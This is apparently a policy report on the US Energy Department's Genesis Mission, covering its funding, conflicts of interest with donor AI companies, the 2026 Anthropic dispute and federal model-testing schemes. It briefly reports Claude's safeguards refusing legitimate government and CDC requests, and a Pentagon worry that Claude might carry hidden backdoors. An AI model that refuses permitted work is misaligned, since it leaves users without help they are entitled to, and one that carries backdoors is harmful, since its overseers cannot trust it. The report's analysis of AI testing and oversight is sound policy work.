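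In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as diverting. If the department moves money from a nuclear theory grant to a team training AI on nuclear data, Gil can reasonably say that the money still pays for nuclear physics, while the theorist who lost the grant can reasonably say that Genesis took it. But without new money from Congress, a programme of this size has to displace other work, and the physicists have a good case that some of that work is theirs.

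The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in 2026, with extra support for AI and Genesis (*FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*). But a healthy total didn't protect nuclear physicists in 2026, because the department decides how to divide much of the money. The Senate's ceiling might help them more, since it would limit how much of the general research budget could go to Genesis.

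Adrian Cho reported an older fear that the new AI and fusion offices would leave the Office of Science with whatever research nobody else wanted. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer of the department told him. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden White House, similarly told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a replacement for the rest.

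The shortage of money also affects safety. Unless Congress sets aside money for testing the department's own models, testing will compete with building them for funds, and the person who divides the money will usually be a programme manager who has promised results.

### Who tests the department's own models

The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires the Secretary to evaluate the programme in an annual report to the President. The report must cover how the platform is working, how well the laboratories have integrated it, who is using it, what research it has produced, how the partnerships with companies are going, and what further powers the mission needs. The order does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before scientists use it or the department releases it. It also does not require the Secretary to publish the annual report.

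Trump told the Secretary to protect the platform, and some of those protections would reduce the danger from a harmful model. A vetted scientist on a monitored system is less likely to misuse an enzyme design tool than a stranger is. One of the original challenges also calls for data systems with "robust access controls and end-to-end audit logs" (American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026)), which would help investigators find out afterwards who had done what. The department's slides on the platform include "risk ownership", which normally means naming an official who accepts responsibility for a system's risks. It appears beside authentication and access control, so it probably refers to cybersecurity. Even with these protections, the department would still have to test a model to find out whether it could help somebody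 do serious harm.

A duty to test could be set at a lower level, in the terms of a research award, a laboratory's contract or the department's internal AI policies. These are sensible places for detailed rules, but the office that enforces an award's terms is generally the one that paid for the project and wants it to succeed. The department's current call for proposals offers $500,000 to $5 million for teams using new AI models to speed up research, according to Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, a summary for applicants. A team that reported a worrying capability halfway through such a project would give its funder a reason to delay the project.

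Commercial developers face more outside scrutiny, although most of the federal scrutiny is voluntary. The government has asked companies to open their models to outside testers, as Anthropic did with NNSA, and they usually also publish system cards. The Genesis order makes no similar request of the department's own laboratories.

There is a decent argument that the department doesn't need to test its own scientific models as it tests commercial ones, because most are far narrower than Claude or ChatGPT. A commercial frontier model learns from an enormous range of text and will discuss nearly anything with nearly anyone, so a tester has to consider bombs, biological viruses and computer viruses. GridFM 2.0 will deal with power grids, and MIT's particle physics software will speed up calculations that very few people could misuse. Putting these models through NNSA's nuclear tests would waste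 time.

Narrow models can still be dangerous in their own fields, and testing them for danger would require different methods. A tester can ask a chatbot for a bomb design and see whether it refuses. A scientific model typically takes in a structure or a set of measurements and returns a prediction, so there is no conversation from which to guess the user's intentions and little for the model to refuse. A grid model that helps planners find where one more power line would prevent a blackout might also help a saboteur choose which existing line to cut. Tools for designing enzymes or microbes could be more worrying, because the same methods might help a skilled biologist make something harmful. These possibilities don't show that these particular projects are dangerous, but they do suggest that someone outside the project team should examine them.

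Developers of a scientific model can also use some safeguards that are harder for companies to adopt. They know roughly what the model is for, so they can leave the most dangerous data out of its training without making it useless. They can keep it on a closed platform and give access only to people with a reason to use it.

Open-weight release removes the second safeguard. If the department finds a problem after thousands of people have downloaded a model, it can't get the copies back, and users can retrain the model on whatever data its developers left out. IFP suggests that openness is one of the best reasons for the department to build models, since companies keep many of theirs closed. That seems right to me for most of science, and openness is also why the Genesis Open Models Initiative needs testing before release more than any other part of the programme.

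Scientific and commercial models are also becoming less distinct. Nextgov reports that Gil talks about building frontier models tailored to science, and the platform's agents will use general reasoning models to operate specialised ones. A reasoning model that has passed its safety tests may be poor at designing enzymes, but it can do the planning that an enzyme model can't. With a robotic laboratory to carry out the experiments, the two might let a beginner do work that used to take a trained team. Testing each part separately would miss this, so evaluators would have to test the whole system with the tools connected.

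The department already has suitable testers for nuclear risks in NNSA's counterterrorism scientists, who have the clearances and expertise and don't work for Gil. They are considerably more independent of his models than of the OpenAI model their colleagues use for weapons work. Gil could ask them to examine an open model before release, and Wright could have them ordered to do it. But Wright answers to the President for the success of Genesis, so he might prefer not to hear bad news in the week of a launch. For biology, the Commerce Department's testers have more relevant experience and would be further removed from the project.

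The department's record of regulating its own weapons plants is a reason to have outsiders help check its AI models. Most AI models for science are much less hazardous than a plutonium factory, so a full red-team exercise for all 297 projects would be excessive. For most of them, a short screening form would be enough. Teams could be asked whether they plan to release the weights, whether the model deals with pathogens, toxins, nuclear materials or critical infrastructure, and whether an agent will control physical equipment. Particle physicists could continue their work after filling in the form, but enzyme designers would have to wait until someone outside the project had tested their model.

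## Contributions to the Genesis Mission from companies whose models the government tests

Congress has offered Darío Gil much less for the Genesis Mission than he asked for, so he has sought help from industry. "That's why partnerships are important," he told Wilkinson in November while discussing the mission's lack of money. Some of the largest contributors make the models that federal agencies test for danger. NNSA has tested models from at least one of them, Anthropic.

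### How the consortium works

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. Such memorandums are usually statements of intent rather than binding contracts. *DOE Recruits 24 AI Giants for Genesis Mission, From OpenAI to NVIDIA* (Almeida, 2026) lists all 24, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. On February 9, 2026, the department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium to organise help from such organisations.

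The consortium is a membership body that the department does not run directly. Its administrator is TechWerx, which belongs to the nonprofit research institute RTI International, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). RTI manages TechWerx under a partnership intermediary agreement, a type of agreement Congress created so that outside bodies could help federal laboratories work with small firms and universities. The department is using these agreements as a pilot, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

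TechWerx can introduce a company to a laboratory, but the two need a further agreement to work together. ExecutiveGov, another trade site, describes two other routes. Under a cooperative research agreement, a laboratory and a company pool staff and equipment. The second route, an "other transaction", is a flexible agreement that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules, so the department has to write any conflict-of-interest terms into the agreement itself. The Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) is its template for Genesis research awards. Teams that win these awards may also need an "AI Bridge" agreement to work with the department's laboratories, including NNSA's.

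In July the consortium consisted of all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies (Department of Energy (2026)). By November it had about 70 outside members. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which provide much of NNSA's nuclear expertise, therefore belong to the same consortium that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI support.

Members contribute computing, cloud services, access to models, technical expertise and, in some cases, cash. In return they get a single point of contact with the department, help in finding partners and applying for funding, and places in working groups on data, computing, robotics, and the development and validation of AI models. "Validation" presumably means checking whether a scientific model gives correct answers, not whether it is dangerous.

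Companies also benefit from the department's research awards. Large teams applying for the $293 million it offered in March had to include a private partner. The first 278 winning teams included more companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits, according to Wilkinson (2026), *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

### What the companies pledged

On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin attributed the full $2.4 billion to these five companies, but their pledges total $2 billion, so the other six partners presumably account for the rest.

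The pledges cover different periods and purposes. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page says its funding will last three years. Nvidia will spread its contribution over five years and divide it among university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government. Nvidia has not said how much each will get (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*), so some of the $1 billion may never reach the Department of Energy.

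The October total also seems to include earlier promises. The department had announced more than $800 million in July. Adding that to the October total would give $3.2 billion, but in November Wilkinson put industry's total at $2.5 billion.

If all 11 partners spread their pledges over five years, as Nvidia will, they would provide $480 million a year, slightly more than the $467.8 million that Senate appropriators would let the department spend on Genesis work in 2027. But a dollar of credits is worth less than a dollar from Congress, because a laboratory can't use it to hire a physicist and the company sets the price of what it gives away. In July, for example, OpenAI offered researchers up to $10 million of usage for $2.5 million, a discount that may also help it win customers. Credits also don't reserve machines. The companies sell the same computing time to commercial customers, and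 it is unclear how they will set some aside for scientists.

The help can still be very useful. In *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (2026), the Google executives Kohli and Narain describe a microscope at the National Laboratory of the Rockies that used to take more than 90 minutes to calibrate. With Gemini, Google's AI model, it takes about 13. Google also promised a year of Gemini access to tens of thousands of people at the national laboratories, including managers and support staff. Some laboratories may have reorganised their work around Gemini by the end of that year, and to keep using it they will need either more money or an extension from Google.

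Some of the contributions resemble what evaluators need. OpenAI promised "trusted national-laboratory leaders" early access to selected models and features so that they could prepare to use them. Evaluators also need early access, because a company can fix a problem much more easily before release than after. In both cases, OpenAI decides who gets the model and when.

### Which donors the department tests

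The table compares the five reported pledges with the federal testing that the public knows about.

| Company | Pledge | Nuclear testing by the Department of Energy | Testing by the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion over five years | None announced | None announced |
| AMD | $500 million | None announced | None announced |
| OpenAI | $200 million | None announced | Yes, by agreement |
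| Anthropic | $150 million over three years | Yes, by NNSA from April 2024 | Yes, by agreement |
| Google | $150 million | None announced | Yes, by agreement |

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that both contributes to the department's main AI programme and submits its models to the department's testers. It made its pledge even though President Trump had earlier in the year ordered agencies to stop using its technology. When it joined the mission in 2025, Anthropic proposed that its engineers build AI agents for the department and connect Claude to scientific instruments. It also suggested using Claude for research "at the frontier of nuclear technology". Claude's knowledge of nuclear physics, which NNSA tests for danger, is therefore also part of what Anthropic offers Gil's scientists.

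OpenAI has closer ties to the weapons laboratories, which use its model on a classified computer. Neither OpenAI nor NNSA has announced that the company's models were tested for nuclear risks, though NNSA may have tested them in secret. Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on biological evaluations, so the department has had some part in assessing its models.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models of all three developers and has similar agreements with Microsoft and xAI. Having Commerce run the tests only partly separates the donors from their evaluators. CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group through which Department of Energy experts can help test models for national security risks. CAISI is also part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is contributing to Genesis, according to the White House's *Trump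 Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

### What the conflict rules cover

Federal law has many rules on conflicts of interest, but the main ones apply to contractors and individual officials. They are much weaker when a whole department has a reason to stay on good terms with a company.

Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres. The government gives these contractor-run institutions unusual access to its own data and to companies' private information. In return, federal purchasing rules require them to be objective, independent and free from organisational conflicts of interest, and not to use that access to compete with private firms. A laboratory that graded Claude's answers while using free Claude credits for its experiments would arguably have such a conflict. But the rules require the laboratory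 to disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of Energy, which also wants the credits.

The contracts for running the laboratories add a more specific clause on organisational conflicts of interest. If the company that ran Livermore owned part of OpenAI, it would have to disclose this, and the department could restrict its work or end the contract. The clause is harder to apply to donated computing. A contractor might earn a better annual grade, and so a larger fee, because free credits had helped its scientists finish a Genesis project. A lawyer could argue that this gives the contractor an interest in the donor's goodwill. A contracting officer, who also works for the department, would decide whether this was a conflict.

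The law on officials' financial interests is stricter because breaking it is a crime. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, a federal employee may not work on a matter that could affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. An NNSA official who has a large holding in Google's parent company, or who is discussing a job at Google, should therefore stay away from a test of Gemini. However, the law doesn't apply to the laboratories' contractor employees, who follow their employers' conflict rules. It also doesn't treat a benefit to the department as a benefit to the official, so it wouldn't cover any interest Gil had in getting OpenAI's credits for the department.

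Federal agencies generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts, because otherwise they could get around the limits on their budgets. A statute allows the Secretary of Energy to accept gifts of property that help the department do its work, and it doesn't exclude gifts from companies whose products the department evaluates.

Congress was more careful when it let the Office of Government Ethics accept gifts. It told the office to write criteria for deciding whether a gift would cast doubt on its fairness or appear to compromise its integrity. A similar test would suit the Department of Energy, although it might not cover every Genesis contribution, because Google's credits go partly to award winners outside the government and OpenAI's discount is a sale. The department didn't say in its July announcement which legal authority covers which pledge.

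The government's ordinary purchasing rules require a conflict-of-interest review when it hires a private evaluator, but not when a department does the testing itself. For example, if Anthropic had promised $150 million in support to a consultancy's biggest project, and the government wanted to hire that consultancy to test Claude, a contracting officer would have to look for conflicts before signing. The officer would then have to remove or reduce any serious conflict, or ask a senior official to waive the rule.

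### Whether the contributions could affect a test

No public evidence shows that a contribution has changed a test result, and there are good reasons to think contributions might not. NNSA's testers have a separate budget account, don't answer to Gil, and may never use a donated credit. Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60 percent of the $2.4 billion pledged, and a bad result for one company's chatbot would hardly hurt them because they sell chips to many AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for about a fifth.

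Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another, so if Anthropic withdrew over a finding it disliked, the other two would probably be eager to supply its users at the laboratories. Anthropic would also have to explain publicly why it had stopped helping American scientists, and a government finding that its model was too useful for building bombs would be a poor reason to give.

Competition among developers offers less protection when a finding applies to all of them. NNSA might find that every leading model gives too much help to engineers in a foreign weapons programme. No developer would welcome this finding, and the department could not turn to an unaffected rival for replacement credits. Nvidia might also object if the finding led to restrictions that reduced demand for its chips.

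NNSA has its own budget account, but it is also tied to the mission. Its laboratories and plants belong to the consortium. Exchange Monitor's *White House announces $5 billion in federal investments to Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA is working with the Pentagon to speed up design, testing and certification with AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who oversees both NNSA and the mission, could protect a donor without suppressing a finding. He could ask for another round of tests, which might be quite reasonable but would delay the result until after the next summit.

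The companies wouldn't have to threaten anyone either, because officials already know an unhappy company could withdraw its credits as well as its models. A tester who wanted to keep getting new models early might soften a report without hearing from the company or Wright.

A conflict of interest exists even if nobody has acted on it. A judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its case even if she is sure she would be fair, because nobody else can know what influenced her decision. Outsiders can't even read the decision in a classified evaluation. The department has such a conflict with Anthropic, and would have one with OpenAI or Google if NNSA tested their models. Its seriousness depends mostly on how much Genesis needs those companies, and each cut Congress makes to Gil's budget request increases that need.

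The department could reduce the conflict without giving up the contributions. It could publish what each company gave, how the company valued it, and which laboratories received it. It could pay for any commercial access its testers need, so that they don't depend on donated credits. It could also send each finding to Wright and another agency at the same time, which would make the finding harder to delay or soften. President Biden's 2024 memorandum required something similar until Trump cancelled it.

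## The 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's models and its effect on nuclear-risk evaluation

The Department of Energy might test a company's models too leniently if that company helps the department. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and another department created the opposite risk, that NNSA might have to stop testing Anthropic's models altogether.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

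The Pentagon had been using Claude for national security work since 2024. In autumn 2025 it began discussing a wider deployment with Anthropic and asked the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself.

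Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Few commanders would accept that, especially with a nuclear missile on its way to the United States. Salem, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the two sides argued about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down such a missile.

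Both positions were reasonable, and both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to his terms. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." He gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out and said the government "will not do business with them again".

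Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems, and officials had typically reserved it for foreign adversaries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). He made the designation formal in March under two statutes (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

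### What stopped at the Department of Energy

Trump's order also applied to the Department of Energy, which had no part in the dispute. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology."

Those uses included ordinary laboratory work. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley, a science laboratory. Axios relied on public reports, so other laboratories may also have used it.

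NNSA went further than a review and, in the week of March 2, told its teams to "pause work" that it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used," and sent "stop-work" orders to Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's later ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), describes these steps in one sentence and does not say whether the work included testing for nuclear risk.

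NNSA's instruction probably covered red teaming as well as Livermore's everyday use of Claude, unless the agency made an exception that Lin didn't mention. When NNSA pays a scientist to question Claude about nuclear weapons, it is funding work that uses Anthropic's model.

The stop-work orders also suggest that Anthropic was working for NNSA under an agreement, since such an order normally suspends work a contractor has already promised to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found only one contract with Anthropic in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. NNSA may have used a subcontract, or an agreement that doesn't appear in the database. The work is hard to identify, but it could have been support for the tests, further development of the nuclear classifier, or software for weapons scientists.

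The classifier was less exposed to the order because Anthropic runs it on its own service and could keep checking the public's conversations with Claude without government help. Improving it without NNSA would be harder. After a long break in work with NNSA, the classifier would still work, but it would screen only for the risks NNSA had identified in 2025.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also obeyed the order and, the day after Trump's post, refused a request to authorise a Claude model. Its staff may have lost a useful tool, but they could use a competitor's model instead. NNSA's testers had no substitute, because testing Gemini reveals very little about what information Claude will give the public.

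### Whether testing a model counts as using it

Trump's post made no exception for testing. An official could have read "use" narrowly, to mean relying on Claude for an agency's own work. The post was about a supplier's terms of service, and a "phase out period" makes more sense for software an office depends on than for an experiment. But testing a model requires running it, and a testing agreement with Anthropic is arguably a way of doing business with the company.

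An NNSA official would naturally have chosen the broad reading that week. The President had accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk, and pausing a test for a few weeks was much safer for an official's career than explaining an exception to the White House.

Trump's order threatened NNSA's tests, but the supply chain designation, which was narrower, did not. Hegseth's original post seemed to bar any company that worked for the military from dealing with Anthropic. This could have affected the national laboratories, because some of the companies that run them also have military contracts. But the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later told Lin that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, including other federal work. On that view, a laboratory could use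 Claude on a project for the Department of Energy but not on one for the Pentagon.

The government could have responded to its distrust of Anthropic without stopping the tests. If officials really thought the company was hostile, they had reason to stop scientists from depending on Claude, and perhaps to stop giving Anthropic's staff sensitive lists of nuclear warning signs. They would also have had reason to test Claude more. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Claude "could contain hidden biases or backdoors," and testing is one of the main ways to look for those.

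Testing can't prove that a model has no hidden flaws, so the Pentagon might reasonably refuse to rely on Claude in a war even if it passed every test. That argument doesn't apply to NNSA's red teaming, which is meant to find out what the model could reveal to a terrorist, whatever its maker's intentions.

Trump's order could easily have included an exception for nuclear-risk testing. When Congress banned TikTok from government devices in 2022, it called for exceptions for national security activities and security researchers. Similar wording would have let NNSA continue testing Claude while the laboratories removed it from their desktops.

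### From the injunction to the Genesis Mission

Lin temporarily blocked the order on March 26. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which the Department of Energy posted on its website, barred agencies from enforcing Trump's directive or leaving in place any instruction that carried it out. Lin wrote in the accompanying opinion, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that the measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the government.

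The injunction took effect a week later, so NNSA's instruction to pause work was legally in force for about a month. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, then made Claude available to them again. But Lin did not order anyone to work with Anthropic. NNSA could restart its tests or end them for a lawful reason of its own, and it is unclear which it did.

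A month's pause matters more in AI research than in nuclear physics. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that alarmed officials. If NNSA's testers had been idle since early March, they had missed the weeks just before the announcement, when testing would have been most useful. Anthropic did brief senior officials from several agencies before it gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos, so it was still sharing information with a government it was suing. It also had an obvious interest in repairing the relationship.

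The White House was also interested in working with Anthropic. Senior officials there met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17 to discuss it, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around the time of the meeting, according to news reports cited in Lin's August ruling.

Relations soured again in June, when the administration made Anthropic disable its newest models. According to PBS, Anthropic said officials had cited unspecified national security concerns. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the clash partly to personalities and partly to the government's difficulty keeping up with the technology. That month Trump also cancelled President Biden's memorandum on AI testing, so any NNSA official who wanted to restart work on Claude could no longer cite a public presidential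 instruction.

The two lawsuits ended differently. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. That finding covered the Department of Energy and all the other defendant agencies except a few that had not helped carry out the order. She also found that the government had penalised Anthropic without giving it a fair chance to respond.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court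 upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

The two courts considered different statutes, so both rulings can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. The appeals court's decision did not revive Trump's order to the rest of the government.

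Less than two weeks later, on October 8, Wilkinson reported that Anthropic was among the companies supporting the Genesis Mission. Anthropic had signed up in December 2025, about two months before Trump's order, for a partnership it described as lasting several years. It was already arguing with the Pentagon over contract terms at the time. Lin's injunction removed the legal obstacle to continuing the partnership, but no court required the department to accept Anthropic's help, so officials must have decided that they wanted it. Gil's shortage of computing probably made that decision easier.

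The quarrel had not formally ended. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering "further review."

Anthropic's contribution also does not show that NNSA has resumed its tests, because Gil's side of the department, not NNSA, runs the Genesis partnership. Scientists at Berkeley could be using donated Claude credits while NNSA's red team is still waiting for permission to use the model.

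### The public kept using Claude

Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart the day after Trump told agencies to stop using it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion by early April, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ending government purchases of Claude couldn't remove the model's risks to the public, which were probably growing as more people used it.

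Military and intelligence users have Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the public version of Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. On the public version, Anthropic's safeguards can intervene when they detect dangerous activity. A Pentagon test of Claude Gov before a purchase would therefore be weak evidence of whether the public version would help someone build a bomb. NNSA would need to test the public version as well, whether or not any agency wanted to buy Claude.

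A buyer and a safety tester may also want different behaviour from the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in court. NNSA had been helping Anthropic build a safeguard against nuclear misuse. A safety tester might want the model to refuse a stranger the same request that a government epidemiologist needs answered. Separate versions of the model can satisfy both, but officials could still mistake a strong public safeguard for a sign that the supplier is uncooperative.

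The law that protects NNSA's evaluators from Gil didn't protect them from this dispute, because it limits who inside the department can give them orders, and Trump's order came from above the department. Moving the tests to another executive agency wouldn't have helped either, since the order went to all of them. Evaluators could be free of pressure to produce a favourable result and still have to stop work because of an argument about autonomous weapons.

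NNSA could make its testing harder to interrupt by keeping testing agreements separate from purchases of software or services and by securing the right to keep each model it tests. Anthropic told Lin that it cannot alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not dispute this. If NNSA's classified computers work the same way, its scientists could keep testing an installed copy during any later dispute with the company, but they would still need its cooperation to get newer models.

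## Frontier model testing at the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency

The Department of Energy is one of three parts of the US government that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly tests whether models can help with hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, tests how well models can hack. CAISI builds no frontier models, so anyone worried about the Department of Energy's conflict of interest might reasonably want CAISI to run the nuclear tests instead.

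In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the administration's new term for AI. It has done most of its work so far under the old name.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, about four weeks after President Biden's memorandum on AI testing, the Commerce Department announced a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, chairs the group and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

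Members lend the taskforce experts and equipment, and they jointly develop new tests and run red-team exercises. The subjects include nuclear and radiological security as well as cyber, chemical and biological threats.

Ten Department of Energy laboratories joined the taskforce at the start. The department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the three weapons laboratories plus Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. All ten now also belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, and Argonne, Brookhaven and Idaho lead Genesis projects. A Commerce official chairs the taskforce, but much of its scientific expertise comes from laboratories that build AI and receive help from the companies whose models the government tests.

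The chair also has limited power. CAISI can ask Los Alamos for a physicist, but it can't order another department's scientists to run a test, meet a deadline, or change their findings.

### How CAISI gets models

Companies give CAISI their models under voluntary agreements, the first of which were with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those two agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

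*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June the White House was still pressing Meta to join the voluntary reviews that other developers had accepted.

Developers frequently send CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose the normal version of a model refuses 95 out of 100 dangerous chemistry questions. Testers can't tell from the refusals whether the model could answer those questions correctly. If a version without safeguards answers all 100 and chemists mark 60 of the answers correct, the testers know that the normal version was refusing questions the model could answer.

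The May agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. In principle, NNSA's scientists could therefore test an unreleased xAI or Microsoft model for nuclear risk without a separate agreement with the company. Neither CAISI nor NNSA has announced such a test.

In February 2025, CAISI also began a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for public and private customers. The partnership produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which got about half the answers right, while the best got about two thirds. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use.

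Scale keeps the DualChem questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but it could still publish the overall scores. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and a similar partnership for nuclear weapons would be much harder to arrange, because Scale's experts would need clearances to write the most useful questions and a classified computer to mark the answers on. Scale also has private-sector customers, so hiring it for more tests would raise conflict-of-interest questions.

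### Who would lead a nuclear test

NNSA would almost certainly lead any test of a model for nuclear risk, even though it has had no public presidential instruction to do so since President Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum. NIST's current *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's work as unclassified evaluations of risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." That wording could cover nuclear risk, but the centre would need people who were allowed to know whether an answer about a warhead was correct.

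A company might give CAISI a new model a month before release. CAISI would run its own tests and, through TRAINS, invite NNSA to run the nuclear ones. NNSA would test the model on a classified computer, as it did with Claude. CAISI would probably tell the company about any problem, as far as secrecy rules allowed, because it is the industry's main contact in the government. CAISI could also influence the timing of the test and which version of the model NNSA received. But unless CAISI had its own nuclear experts with security clearances, it couldn't check NNSA's result.

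Biden's memorandum also gave the Commerce and Energy departments roles in each other's work. The White House told the Department of Energy to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests of chemical and biological risks, so the department's role extended beyond nuclear risks. It also told agencies that develop public AI models trained largely on biological or chemical data to follow guidance from Commerce's AI Safety Institute where feasible.

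That second instruction could have applied to some of the Genesis Mission's own models, such as tools for designing enzymes or microbes. Commerce would have written the safety guidance and the Department of Energy would have followed it. Trump cancelled the instruction two months before the Department of Energy launched its Genesis Open Models Initiative. The department's programme managers can still follow Commerce's advice, but they are no longer under a presidential order to do so.

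### What Executive Order 14409 does

On June 2, 2026, three days before he cancelled Biden's memorandum, Trump signed an order creating a separate scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, 60 days to set it up. It has four main steps:

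1. The three agencies develop a classified benchmark, which is a standard test of a model's cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and CISA's director, among others.
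3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to give early access to organisations that can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The shorter period could be too short for thorough testing. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

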